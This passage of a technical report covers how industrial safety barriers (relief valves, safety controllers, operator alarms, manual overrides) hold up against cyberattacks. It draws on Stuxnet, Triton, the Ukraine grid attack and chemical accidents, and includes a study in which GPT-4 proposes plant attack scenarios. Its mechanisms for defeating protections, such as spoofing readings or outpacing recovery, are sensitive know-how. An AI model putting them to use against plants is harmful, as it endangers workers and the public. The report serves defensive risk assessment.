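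Stuxnet 0.5 appears to have used those same valves to cause the danger. The institute found that it closed 330 of them, on 110 centrifuges in a cascade of about 164, which isolated roughly two-thirds of the cascade. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, called this an overpressure attack. In a passage that Quotables (2018) reproduces, he explains that the malware took over the protection controllers and disconnected their legitimate program from the electrical inputs and outputs. The original program ran only when the malware allowed it, and it could not read the plant's actual state or move a valve.

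Nobody outside the operation seems to know how much damage this did. In Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*, Langner says that the results are unknown and that the attackers tried something different in 2009. The case is therefore weak evidence about physical consequences, though it shows that Stuxnet's makers knew about the protection system at Natanz.

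### Defences and their limits

A physical key switch gives strong protection for little money, provided staff use it. The FBI recommends auditing the keys and showing operators an alarm whenever a safety controller is in program mode. Petro Rabigh had such alarms, so they help only if someone treats them as urgent. ICS-CERT adds that some plants change so often that engineers have to reprogram their safety controllers frequently, and each change gives attackers another opportunity. For safety controllers without a key switch, the ISAGCA article suggests a software lock that a supervisor must release before an engineer can make a change, although an attacker with both people's credentials could presumably release it too.

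Network barriers can let readings out of the safety system without letting commands in. Dragos describes firewalls that give other systems read-only access to the safety controllers. These work unless an attacker finds a weakness in them. A data diode is stricter, because its hardware can carry data in only one direction. US agencies recommend one-way links "whenever possible" in CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*. But a diode cannot stop malware that arrives on a technician's USB drive, so the FBI also recommends scanning removable media and connecting the safety workstation only to its own network.

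Change detection can catch what gets past these measures. The ISAGCA article recommends regular reports of every new program and altered instrument setting, which staff compare with the plant's work permits to find changes that no permit explains. Such reports could have exposed Triton between June and August if they had come from equipment the attackers had not compromised. Idaho National Laboratory counts 14 signs that staff could plausibly have noticed in the 90 days before the August shutdown. Such signs look clearer in hindsight, but the June shutdown alone was a good reason to check the controller for unauthorised changes.

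In June 2018, Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability that Triton had used, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use. Newer controllers check the digital identity of whoever tries to program them, though ICS-CERT cautioned that an attacker who controls the engineering workstation could use the identity stored on it. A hardwired trip avoids this problem because it acts through a fixed circuit and has no program to change.

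### The security risk assessment

Since its 2016 edition, IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment to identify the vulnerabilities of every SIS. StJohn-Green criticises the requirement for not defining what the assessment should contain or when companies should repeat it. Hazards such as a runaway reaction change slowly, but a newly discovered software flaw can make a safety controller vulnerable overnight. He therefore wants companies to reassess whenever the risk changes, not only on a fixed schedule.

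NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, published a worksheet called NA 163 for assessing an SIS. ISA-TR84.00.09, a technical report whose 2017 edition the ISAGCA article describes, sets out a longer procedure. The team takes the worst consequences from the plant's existing hazard study, then looks for any hazard scenario in which an attacker could both cause the initiating event and defeat every barrier by digital means.

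The reactor's runaway is not such a scenario if the relief valve is large enough to handle it, because the valve has no digital connection. If the valve is too small, the team should try to add a barrier with no cyber vulnerability. If the team cannot do this, the ISAGCA article advises treating an attack as more likely to succeed and planning much stronger security.

Kenexis' *How to Quickly Determine if Safety Functions are Vulnerable* describes a shorter method. Reviewers check whether each safety function has any wired or wireless connection and, if so, whether compromising the function would matter. A function backed by an adequate relief valve may need no further work. If a compromise would matter, the reviewers set a security target, or remove the connection if that is cheaper. Their judgment is only as reliable as their knowledge of the relief valve.

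### How closely to integrate control and safety

There are stronger engineering reasons to integrate the safety and control systems than Triton may suggest. Besides the savings, integration lets operators see the safety system's state, including any active bypasses, on their normal displays. Comparing the two systems' readings can expose a frozen transmitter, as it did at Honeywell. A completely separate safety network loses many of these benefits and may make random failures harder to find. Security measures can also interfere with safety. StJohn-Green mentions encryption, which protects a command from tampering but adds a component that could fail when the command is needed.

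Supporters of strict separation reply that nobody can list all the ways into a connected system. StJohn-Green argues that an analysis of possible attacks can never be shown to be complete, because it depends on the analysts' imagination and some flaws may still be undiscovered. Removing a connection protects against attacks through it whether or not anyone has thought of them. The main drawback is that an engineer has to walk to the safety workstation to make a change. Dragos expects such changes to be much less frequent than changes to the ordinary control system.

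Most of the benefits of integration come from reading the safety system's data, whereas the worst attacks require changing its program or settings. A one-way link can therefore keep most of the benefits while blocking remote changes. Shared workstations, shared passwords and remote programming are harder to justify because they mainly save time and money. At Petro Rabigh, only very large savings would have justified letting an intruder reach the safety controllers from the ordinary control system.

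## Relief valves, mechanical interlocks and hardwired protection

Most hazardous plants have relief valves and other devices that act through pressure, heat or force alone, so access to the plant's safety controllers does not give an intruder control over them. Many of these designs are older than computers. However, the devices sometimes fail, and engineers choose each one with particular events in mind.

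### How a relief valve opens and closes

In the usual relief valve design, a spring presses a disc down onto the top of a nozzle, and the contents of the vessel push up on the disc from below. The valve should open at a chosen pressure, called the set pressure. *The Effects of Maintenance Actions on the PFDavg* (Bukowski, Goble and colleagues, 2014) gives the normal process pressure as about 80 to 90% of the set pressure, so the spring keeps the valve shut. If the pressure rises past the set pressure, the disc lifts and fluid escapes. When the pressure has fallen far enough, the spring pushes the disc back onto the nozzle.

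The force the spring must exert is the set pressure multiplied by the area of the nozzle. To hold a nozzle of 10 square centimetres shut up to 10 bar, the spring must press with 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100 kg load. Once the disc starts to lift, the escaping fluid usually pushes on a wider area of it, so many valves snap open, then close only once the pressure is somewhat below the set pressure. HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems* gives response times from tenths of a second to more than a second. That is fast enough when pressure builds over several seconds, as in many runaway reactions, but explosions inside a vessel need other protection.

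A relief valve that sticks open can also be dangerous. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Safety Relief Valves Fail to Provide Safety or Relief* recounts how one stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Cooling water escaped and the reactor core overheated. That valve was power-operated, meaning it opened on a signal, so a device labelled "relief valve" on a drawing may not be purely mechanical.

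### Other devices that need no program

A rupture disc is a thin sheet, usually of metal, that bursts at a chosen pressure. It opens within milliseconds and is less likely than a valve to become blocked, but it cannot close again, so the vessel may lose much of its contents. HSE warns that the bursting pressure depends on temperature. A disc specified for a hot process is stronger when cold, and might then hold until the pressure exceeds the vessel's limit.

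Mechanical overspeed trips stop turbines from spinning too fast. In a common design, a spring holds a small weight inside the rotating shaft. The outward force on the weight rises with the square of the speed, so running 10% too fast increases the force by 21%. At the trip speed, the weight moves outwards and strikes a lever, which releases a latch and lets the steam valve slam shut.

A trapped-key interlock forces people to operate equipment in a safe order. For example, a reactor might have two relief valves, each with an isolation valve beneath it so that technicians can remove the relief valve for testing. A single key unlocks both isolation valves, and each lock traps the key while its valve is closed. Nobody can close the second isolation valve until the first is open again, so at least one relief valve always stays connected to the reactor.

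A traditional motor overload relay contains a strip made of two metals that expand at different rates when the motor's current warms them. Too much current bends the strip until it opens a contact and cuts the motor's power. The strip takes time to warm up, so the brief surge when a motor starts does not trip the relay. Some pumps draw less current when their outlet is blocked, which would not trip an overload relay. *Security PHA Review*, a presentation by Marszal, the head of the engineering firm Kenexis, therefore includes relays that also respond to too little current.

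An analogue trip circuit does the same job as a safety function without running a program. A typical transmitter sends a current of 4 milliamps at the bottom of its range and 20 at the top. If the range is 0 to 10 bar, a trip limit of 8 bar corresponds to 16.8 milliamps. In *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, Marszal and McGlone (2019) propose sending a copy of this signal to a simple relay. When the current passes the limit, the relay cuts power to the solenoid on the safety valve, and the valve moves to its safe position whatever the safety controller does.

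This circuit's independence depends on the transmitter. In the book's design, the signal comes from the transmitter that already serves the safety controller, whereas Marszal's presentation specifies an analogue one. If the shared transmitter is a smart instrument, a remote change to its settings could send a false signal to both the relay and the controller. If they also share a valve, a seized valve would defeat both.

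| Device | What makes it act | Possible digital path |
|---|---|---|
| Spring-loaded relief valve | Pressure on a disc | None, but power-operated types respond to a signal |
| Rupture disc | Pressure on a thin sheet | None |
| Mechanical overspeed trip | Outward force on a rotating weight | None, but many newer turbines use electronic trips instead |
| Trapped-key interlock | Position of a lock and possession of a key | None, unless a controller can release the key |
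| Motor overload relay | Heat from the motor's current | None in the metal-strip type; electronic types may be on a network |
| Analogue trip circuit | Size of an electric current | None in the relay, but possible in the transmitter |

### Equipment strong enough for the worst pressure

Engineers can sometimes remove the need for a protective device. The pressure a pump can produce is limited, even against a closed valve. Marszal suggests installing pipework rated above that limit, so that a blocked outlet cannot burst the pipes. This protection needs no moving parts or signals. HSE also advises designers to consider equipment that can withstand the highest feasible pressure before they choose a relief system.

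The protection can still disappear over the years if corrosion thins the pipe or someone installs a more powerful pump without checking the pipe's rating. For a reactor, the highest feasible pressure may be far more than a practical vessel could withstand, in which case the designers have to rely on venting.

### What a relief valve is sized for

A relief system can pass only a limited flow. To size one, designers list the events that could overpressurise a vessel, such as an external fire, an operating error, a utility failure or an excessive reaction. They calculate how fast fluid would have to leave in each event and size the system for the largest flow. HSE calls the availability and accuracy of data on the reacting chemicals one of the biggest problems in sizing, and recommends checking one calculation method against others.

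Suppose designers sized a reactor's relief valve for a cooling failure in which the reaction gives off 1 kg of gas per second. As a rule of thumb, many reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise, so a mixture 20°C hotter than the designers assumed would give off about 4 kg per second. Gas flow through the valve is roughly proportional to the absolute pressure, so the valve could vent that much gas only at about four times the intended pressure. The vessel might well burst first, even though the valve had opened on time.

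Something very similar happened at a caramel colouring factory in Louisville in November 2024. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), describes how the valve that normally vented vapour from the reactor stayed closed for 18 minutes, although a PLC was commanding it to open. The mixture grew hotter, and its sugar decomposed faster than the cooling system could control. The rupture disc and relief valve opened as designed at about 75 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), the reactor's rated limit. The pressure dipped and then climbed again, and about three minutes later the reactor burst at 237 psig.

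The CSB found that the relief system would have needed to be four times larger. Staff had based it on another reactor's system, and the factory had no documents explaining that system's design. After tests on another product revealed a similar hazard in 2012, the company had enlarged the relief systems of two other reactors, but the team that designed this one did not know. According to the CSB's modelling, the rupture disc would have saved the reactor if the company had left out the smaller relief valve behind it. A stronger vessel would have been a difficult alternative, since gas from the mixture was still at 490 psig after cooling in a sealed laboratory test.

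ioMosaic's *Lessons In Chemical Process Safety* (2023) describes the same gap in knowledge at T2 Laboratories, where the company had not recognised the runaway hazard of its own product. Engineers cannot size a valve for a reaction they do not know about.

The CSB could not establish why the Louisville vent valve stayed closed, and its report describes no attack. But the accident began with a control valve in the wrong position, which an intruder with control of equipment might also cause. The last mechanical barrier then worked as designed but was inadequate.

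### How often relief valves fail to open

Some of the best published data on relief valve reliability come from the Savannah River Site, a US government nuclear complex in South Carolina that tests all its relief valves in one workshop. *Statistical Performance Evaluation of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Reliability Improvements* (Watson, Gross and Harris, 2015) analysed tests of 1,447 used valves between May 2003 and August 2014. Technicians raised the pressure until each valve opened. For 29 valves (2.0%), this took at least 1.3 times the set pressure, which counts as a failed test. Of these, 15 (1.0% of the total) needed at least 1.5 times the set pressure, and the industry regards such valves as stuck shut.

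The valves had been installed almost four years earlier, on average. Halving the share of failed tests, as with Havtil's results, gives an average probability of failure on demand of 0.5% to 1%. That is comparable to a SIL 2 safety function, so against ordinary accidents a well-maintained relief valve is about as reliable as a good automatic trip.

Maintenance seems to make relief valves more reliable. Savannah River replaced some parts that corroded easily, capped outlets against rain and birds' nests, and banned some models with high failure rates. The share of valves that opened at more than about 10% above their set pressure fell from 9.5% before early 2011 to 5.2% afterwards. Watson and colleagues found most of this improvement in valves on air systems. The share with more serious failures also fell, from 2.3% to 1.2%, but there were too few to rule out chance.

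Some kinds of valve do much worse. Bukowski and colleagues looked at 195 tests of small, low-pressure valves that combined stainless steel with carbon steel, all done at the same site from 2003 to September 2012. In thirteen tests (6.7%), the valve was stuck shut. The researchers had picked these valves because earlier work linked their features to failure, so the rate does not apply to valves in general. They blamed seven of the thirteen failures on the site's practices: four valves were long overdue for testing, two contained an unsuitable material and one stood outdoors without protection. Two more failures, three years apart, came from a single valve that had passed its test when new, even though its manufacturer had assembled it with the wrong spring.

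New valves can stick as well. *Investigation of Adhesion Formation* (Bukowski, Gross and Goble, 2013) found that the disc and seat adhered to some degree in about 46% of new valves with stainless steel in these parts. Most of them still opened. The 2014 study estimates a 0.8% chance that a new valve of the vulnerable type is stuck shut by adhesion, which is a good reason to test valves before installing them.

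Other data sets are harder to compare. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review *Issue 165* reports 524 failures in 10,063 events, or 5%, in older records from US nuclear plants. But the count included any valve that opened or closed outside its permitted limits, and many of those would still have relieved the pressure. The reviewers assumed that one failure in ten would disable the system the valve served, which gives about 0.5% per demand. Boughton's *Can you rely on your last line of defence?*, an undated trade article with few details, reports that only 66% of nearly 7,000 oil and gas valves lifted within 10% of their set pressure, and that 30% failed to reseat and hold pressure at all.

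*Pressure Relief Device Investigation Testing* (Ball, 2018) reviews 97 tests since 1991 of devices that came from accidents or were under suspicion. Even in this group, 59% opened at no more than 110% of their set pressure. Another 14% opened above 150% of set pressure, stuck, were plugged or only leaked. One valve built in 1967 still worked in 2011, after the tank it served had exploded. Ball concludes that safety valve failure did not cause most of the accidents.

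### Blocked and isolated valves

Testing a relief valve on a bench cannot show whether the path between the valve and the vessel was blocked or closed off in service. Dirt or solidified product can block the inlet, and HSE lists blockage among the characteristic risks of relief valves. Its guidance also forbids isolating a relief device from equipment that is in use.

In June 2008, operators at Goodyear's synthetic rubber plant in Houston, Texas, closed an isolation valve beneath a relief valve to replace a burst rupture disc. The heat exchanger that the relief valve protected later ruptured and released ammonia. One worker died and six were injured, according to the CSB's *Goodyear Houston Case Study* (2011). The plant's procedure required the operators to reopen the isolation valve, but they had not, and the Department of Energy (2011) found that the only record that it was still closed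 was a handwritten note on the work order. With a second relief valve and a trapped-key interlock, the exchanger would have kept one working outlet.

Because of such mistakes, the failure rates from Savannah River are probably too low for plants with weaker maintenance. The mistakes are also a reason for assessors to inspect the installed relief path as well as the valve's test certificate.

### Harm that these devices cannot prevent

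Each device responds to one physical quantity, and much industrial harm occurs without changing that quantity. Petrol overflowed at Buncefield without any dangerous pressure in the tank. Drinking water with too much treatment chemical can flow at normal pressure. A reaction that stays slightly below the set pressure does not open the relief valve, though hours at the wrong temperature could still ruin the product or damage equipment.

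These devices also cannot keep an essential service running. An overspeed trip protects a turbine by stopping it, and an overload relay protects a waterworks pump by cutting off its power.

Opening a relief valve can itself be deadly. The CSB's *Hazards Posed by Discharges from Emergency Pressure-Relief Systems* describes a plant in Pasadena, Texas, where a relief system opened in 2018 and released about 2,350 pounds of ethylene in less than three minutes. The outlet pointed sideways, towards an area where contractors were working. The gas ignited and injured 23 people. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an overfilled tower sent flammable liquid through its relief system and out of a vent stack, and the explosion killed 15 workers. The toxic gas that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984 also escaped through a relief system, after a runaway reaction in a storage tank.

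The CSB urges companies to send dangerous discharges to a flare, which burns them, or to a scrubber, which absorbs them in liquid. But a scrubber depends on pumps, instruments and usually a control system. A relief valve with no digital connection may therefore discharge into equipment that an intruder can reach. If the intruder disabled the scrubber, the valve would still protect the vessel, but the untreated discharge might harm people nearby.

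### Are mechanical safeguards "non-hackable"?

Marszal and McGlone call a device hackable if it is programmable and a malicious person can alter its program. They argue that a cyberattack cannot cause a hazard scenario that has at least one non-hackable safeguard. They write that if a plant has such a safeguard wherever one is needed, a thoroughly trained attacker sitting at an operator's station with full access might shut the process down but could not do physical damage.

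Their main evidence is that cyberattacks on industrial plants had caused very little physical damage by 2019, which they attribute largely to these safeguards. That is plausible, but the record would look much the same if few attackers had tried to cause damage, or if most had lacked the knowledge of the process that Assante and Lee describe. The record also covers attacks by people, mostly from before AI models could help much.

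The claim is right about the device itself. A spring-loaded relief valve is not a network-reachable barrier, because no one can change or block its action through a digital connection. To disable it, an attacker would normally have to be at the plant or persuade someone there to do it. A remote attacker therefore cannot time the valve's failure to coincide with a demand, as they could with a safety controller.

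A mechanical safeguard does not by itself rule out a whole attack scenario. At Savannah River, about one used relief valve in 100 was stuck shut when tested. A screening method that drops a scenario as soon as it finds one mechanical safeguard ignores that chance of failure. More importantly, a remote attacker may be able to create conditions that the device cannot handle. Designers commonly do not plan for combinations of unrelated failures because they would rarely coincide by accident, but an intruder who controls several pieces of equipment could cause them together.

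Marszal and McGlone have a reasonable reply, since their method starts from a plant's hazard study, in which a team judges how effective each safeguard is in each scenario. An undersized valve should therefore not receive full credit. They also acknowledge that ordinary hazard studies need extending to cover deliberate acts. But the guarantee is then only as good as the study. The Louisville factory had not carried out the hazard reviews its own policies required, and its managers did not know that the sugar could react so violently. The reactor had a relief valve, so a reviewer who checked only for one would have passed it.

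A better check is whether the relief system can handle the worst conditions that the control system could produce, including several wrong valve positions at once. If it can, the remaining risk of a burst vessel comes mainly from a stuck, blocked or isolated relief valve. If nobody has calculated this, the relief valve's lack of a digital connection shows only that an attacker cannot switch it off remotely.

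## Operator alarms, manual overrides and the time they need

When the reactor in the example loses cooling, the first barrier is an operator who responds to an alarm. Operators can recognise a false alarm and improvise when equipment fails, which neither a spring nor a safety controller can do. But they are slower than a valve, and they usually see and control the plant through a system an intruder may have entered.

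### Whether the operator has enough time

The operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it, and then the process needs time to respond. All of this has to fit into the time left before harm, which engineers call the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it with a simple division:

Process safety time ≈ (dangerous value − alarm setting) / rate of change

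Suppose the reactor's alarm sounds at 5 bar, the vessel is safe up to 10 bar, and a cooling failure raises the pressure by 0.2 bar a minute. If the trip and the relief valve both failed, the operator would have 25 minutes. The response might take 12:

| Step | At the reactor | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The operator hears the alarm and finds it on the display | 1 |
| Diagnosing | Temperature and flow readings point to lost cooling | 4 |
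| Deciding | The operator chooses to stop the feed, not to restart the cooling | 1 |
| Acting | The operator closes the feed valve and checks that the flow has stopped | 3 |
| Waiting for the process | The chemicals already in the vessel finish reacting and the pressure levels off | 3 |

These times are invented, but Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, also allows five minutes for diagnosing and deciding in a simple unit with an unmistakable alarm, and ten in a complex unit. He generally wants the response to fit into half the process safety time, and this one does, with 30 seconds to spare. Without an alarm, noticing the problem can take far longer. If operators would discover it only on their four-hourly rounds, Bridges counts at least four hours for that step alone.

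The division assumes a steady rise, so it overestimates the time available in an accelerating runaway reaction. Akintoye and Harrow therefore check their estimates with a process simulation. All three upsets they simulated in a distillation unit left much less than the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends for a safety alarm, so the designers could not rely on the operator to respond to any of them. At T2 Laboratories, the reactor burst about ten minutes after operators reported the cooling problem. Bridges would allow about ten minutes in a complex unit just for diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do.

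### The one-in-ten credit

When the operator has enough time to respond, engineers usually give the alarm and the response a combined probability of failure on demand of 0.1. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lets a company claim a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for the pair. If the company claims more, HSE treats the alarm and the operator as a safety instrumented system, which must meet all the requirements of IEC 61511. The 0.1 must cover failures of the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve or pump they operate.

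The 0.1 figure is closer to a convention than to a measurement. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reported that some companies gave alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credited them with reducing it by a factor of 100. Older research on nuclear control rooms, which Bridges cites, suggests that operators have a 90% chance of making a correct diagnosis in ten minutes and a 99% chance in forty. With ten minutes, wrong diagnoses alone would account for the full 0.1, leaving no allowance for a faulty sensor or a stuck valve.

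Bridges accepts a failure probability of 0.1 on expert judgment only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, follows explicit instructions, can complete the response alone and can see whether it is working. Otherwise the plant has to calculate a figure or measure one in drills. His calculation starts from an error rate of 0.0008, for a task that people practise several times a day, and multiplies it by factors for the actual conditions. In his worked example, fatigue doubles the rate, weak rules for spoken communication triple it, and practising only twice a year multiplies it by another 16.5. The result is 0.08, just under the 0.1 limit. With one practice a year, his formula gives about 0.13, which is over the limit. The multipliers are rough, but in this example lack of practice raises the error rate more than fatigue and poor communication combined.

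The operator's response also has to be independent of whatever started the event. An assessment can't credit an operator with correcting an upset that their own mistake caused, because the fatigue or confusion behind the mistake may still be there.

### How an attack removes the credit

Bridges does not regard an alarm on the ordinary control system's display as independent of that system. This precaution is sensible against accidents and becomes critical under attack, because an intruder who can close the cooling valve through the control system may also be able to hold the pressure reading at a normal value. The alarm then stays silent, as Buncefield's alarms did when the gauge stuck, and the operator never begins the first step.

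A misleading reading also contributed to a fatal fire in September 2022 at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio. Naphtha, a light petroleum liquid, overflowed from a tower into a drum meant to supply gas to the refinery's furnaces. The CSB found that the reading on one of the drum's level instruments stopped at about 67%, although the liquid had risen past the top of the instrument's range. Technicians had calibrated the instrument for a denser liquid, so it read too low and its highest alarm never sounded. Workers draining the drum thought the liquid was a solution of water and amine, a chemical used to clean gas.

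Too many alarms can be as harmful as none. According to AIHA (2024), people can respond to no more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, but Toledo's operators received as many as 281. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* counts 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire, an average of about 52 every 10 minutes. It concludes that these alarms contributed to delays and errors. An intruder who disturbed several units at once might cause a similar alarm flood. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the refinery now tracks which operator consoles exceed a set number of alarms in 10 minutes. This tracking should help with both accidents and attacks.

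An attack may also present operators with a fault they have never seen. Bridges gives no credit for a response that requires diagnosing a novel fault. Many companies put their troubleshooting guides on the control system's screens, so an intruder might be able to remove or alter the guides.

Some responses need hardly any diagnosis. If the rule is to stop the feed whenever the pressure passes a certain value, the operator does not need to know whether a pump failed or an intruder closed a valve. The rule still requires an accurate pressure reading, a working way to stop the feed, and someone willing to use it early. At Toledo, one operator thought the situation was a "normal upset" that they could control. The refinery coordinator ordered a shutdown 18 minutes after naphtha began to overflow into the drum, which the CSB judged was too late. The refinery had relied on alarms, operators and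 relief valves for this hazard and had no automatic way to stop the flow.

### When a true alarm comes too late

An attack can succeed even when the alarm works, if the alarm leaves operators too little time to respond. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, present software that plant owners can use to audit their own systems for this weakness. It combines a plant's control programs, alarm rules, recovery procedures and operating records, and searches for attacks that the plant would detect correctly but too late to recover from.

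The researchers tested the recovery method on three testbeds: a miniature factory, and a chemical plant and a waterworks in which real PLCs controlled a simulated process. As soon as a testbed detected an attack, they cut off the attacker's access, and an automated agent carried out the prescribed recovery. In one scenario, a water tank was 96% full when recovery began. The level was rising by about 1.5 percentage points a second and the inlet valve took about three seconds to close, so the tank overflowed even though the response was correct.

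| Testbed | Scenarios tested | Past recovery at detection | Past recovery after improvements | Median time left at detection, where recovery failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 188 | 137 | 38 | 5 seconds |
| Chemical | 171 | 132 | 39 | 18 seconds |
| Water | 158 | 123 | 34 | 7 seconds |
| Total | 517 | 392 (76%) | 111 (21%) | – |

In 222 of the 392 cases, the procedure could not restore the process in time. In the other 170, recovery caused a second problem, for instance when venting a reactor sent more gas to a scrubber than it could treat.

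The software searched specifically for scenarios like these, so the 76% is not a base rate for real attacks. Two general attack generators produced them in only 7% and 8% of cases. RISK uses a language model, GPT-4, to propose scenarios. When the researchers gave the model only the goal, without the analysis of the plant's rules and records, the share fell to 14%. An outsider without this information would probably do worse than the audit, though GPT-4 is far behind current models.

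None of the testbeds had an independently engineered safety system. In a plant that had one, an automatic trip might have prevented harm in many of the 392 cases. Unlike the automated agent, however, a person would need minutes to diagnose the fault and decide what to do, and most of these scenarios left only seconds. Abbas and colleagues point out that people can improvise, but improvising does not shorten the time a valve takes to close.

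The improvements were earlier alarms, limits on how quickly equipment could change its output, and additional recovery steps. They were not tailored to particular attacks, and they resolved 72% of the 392 cases. Two specialised attack detectors caught only 28% and 20% of these attacks early enough. Having more time to recover seems to have helped more than better detection. However, some of the earlier alarms will be false, and too many will make operators slower to respond.

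The researchers also audited the steam boiler of a commercial fertiliser plant, working offline with the boiler's control program, safety logic, recovery guidelines and 12 days of operating data. In the simulation, an attacker lowered the water level, the alarm sounded, and the plant cut off the attacker and began its recovery procedure. The water level kept falling until the protection system shut the boiler down. The shutdown prevented further deterioration but caused an unplanned outage. The plant's engineers confirmed that the weakness was relevant, and the plant revised its guidance so that operators would intervene earlier and check that valves respond.

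RISK counts this as a failed recovery, like the overflowing tank, because the procedure did not achieve its purpose. The physical result was much less serious because the trip worked. The study assumes that an attacker cannot alter the protection system, so it provides no evidence about attacks like Triton.

### Overrides through the network and at the equipment

Even if the operator decides in time to stop the feed, the command still has to reach the valve. A stop button on the control-room display sends a message over the network to a controller, and an intruder who controls the network or the controller can block or reverse the command. A physical button can have the same weakness if it is only an input to a PLC, because the PLC's program determines what happens when someone presses it.

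A hand valve, the manual handle on a circuit breaker and an emergency stop wired directly into a motor's power supply all work without the network and cannot be reached through it, but each needs a person who knows when to use it.

After Buncefield, Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG) recommended in its *WG1 Proposals* that a fuel depot be able to stop a delivery without relying on a distant third party or on communications with a remote site. The group's final report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, calls for a manual way, separate from the automatic overfill system, to stop filling a tank.

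Controls at the equipment usually take longer to use. Bridges wants the time allowed for a response to exceed ten minutes if someone has to go into the plant, and five if they can act from the control room. If the reactor's operator had to spend an extra five minutes reaching a hand valve, the response would take 17 minutes, well over half of the 25 available. The PSLG standards call for checking which valve the operator has to close, how they will identify it, whether they can reach it safely and how long it takes to turn. They also rule out any plan that sends someone close to a vapour cloud. A hardwired stop button in the control room avoids the walk and is often worth its modest cost.

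Local controls can also undermine automatic ones. The standards advise against handwheels that can prevent a shutdown valve from closing when the safety system commands it.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity distributors, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Operators at one company watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open the breakers. They noticed the attack immediately but had little time to respond.

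SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) concludes that the attackers caused the outages by using the companies' own control software. Their malware only helped them prepare or slowed the restoration. The attackers disabled the devices that carried commands to the breakers, erased computers and flooded a call centre with calls. An analyst who worked on an early report told Insurance Journal (2016) that the attackers had "blinded" the operators "in every way possible".

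The companies took the control system offline and sent engineers to the substations, where they restored power within six hours. E&E News reported that this was possible because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. More than two months later, the companies were still running the substations by hand because they could not operate the breakers remotely.

Manual operation could not prevent the outage, but it probably made it much shorter. SANS and E-ISAC recommend measuring an outage by its size and duration. If all 225,000 customers had lost power for the full six hours, the outage would have totaled 1.35 million customer-hours, compared with 5.4 million for a full day. Without manual controls, the companies might have needed days to replace the damaged equipment or find another way to close the breakers.

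The success of manual recovery on a power grid is weaker evidence that it would work at a chemical reactor. When an engineer has to drive to an open breaker, the delay prolongs the outage but does not generally damage the equipment. A runaway reaction may leave operators only minutes to prevent an explosion, and they cannot reverse the damage afterwards by closing a valve.

### Keeping the ability to operate by hand

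Automation lets a company run its substations or pumping stations with fewer people, which leaves fewer to operate them by hand if remote control fails. Suppose 50 substations each need an hour of a crew's time, including the drive. Ten crews could visit them all in five hours, but four crews would need more than twelve. The company would also have to staff the sites for as long as remote control was unavailable, which in Ukraine was more than two months.

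Staff can forget how to operate equipment by hand even if the equipment remains. A senior US security official told E&E News that the Ukrainian crews knew where to go and found the tripped breakers. People who have only ever operated a breaker from a screen may be much slower, because they would have to learn during the attack.

Regular practice takes a lot of time. Bridges describes a chemical plant with 20 operators and 130 alarm responses that count as barriers. Drilling every operator on every response once a year would take 2,600 drills. At a US nuclear plant, each operator spends 60 hours a year demonstrating responses to critical alarms, about 3% of their working time. Bridges thinks a chemical plant could manage with a tenth of that or less, partly by testing random combinations of operators and alarms.

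Automatic control is faster and more consistent than manual operation, and manual work causes accidents of its own, such as the one caused by a closed isolation valve at Goodyear's Houston plant. A more practical policy than a general return to manual operation is to keep local controls for the few actions that would prevent the worst harm or restore an essential service, and to practise those actions. Timed drills with the control-room screens switched off would show whether staff can find the right valve or breaker and reach it in time.

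## Combining barriers into a probability of harm

The example reactor bursts only if the operator, the trip and the relief valve all fail in the same incident. Process engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often that will happen. LOPA multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by each barrier's probability of failure. Assessors can use the same arithmetic for an attack, but some barriers then give far less protection, and there are few data on how much less.

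### The calculation for accidents

Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, place LOPA between a purely qualitative hazard review and a full probabilistic study. A team of engineers takes one hazard scenario, usually from an earlier study, and decides how often the company could tolerate the harm. The team then estimates how often the initiating event occurs, lists the barriers, gives each a probability of failure on demand and calculates:

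Frequency of harm = frequency of initiating event × product of the barriers' probabilities of failure on demand

If the answer is too high, the team adds a barrier or makes the initiating event rarer. For the reactor, the calculation might look like this:

| Event | Illustrative value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| The cooling fails | 0.1 a year | Once in 10 years |
| The alarm and operator fail to stop the runaway | 0.1 | Once in 100 years |
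| The high-pressure trip fails | 0.005 | Once in 20,000 years |
| The relief valve fails | 0.01 | Once in 2 million years |

The result is 5 × 10⁻⁷ bursts a year. All the inputs are illustrative. The figure for each barrier is of the same order of magnitude as those in the evidence, though some field data for shutdown valves are several times worse. LOPA inputs are usually order-of-magnitude estimates, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

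"Once in 2 million years" means that 20,000 such reactors would have about one burst a century between them. It is not a forecast for one vessel, which the company will scrap within decades.

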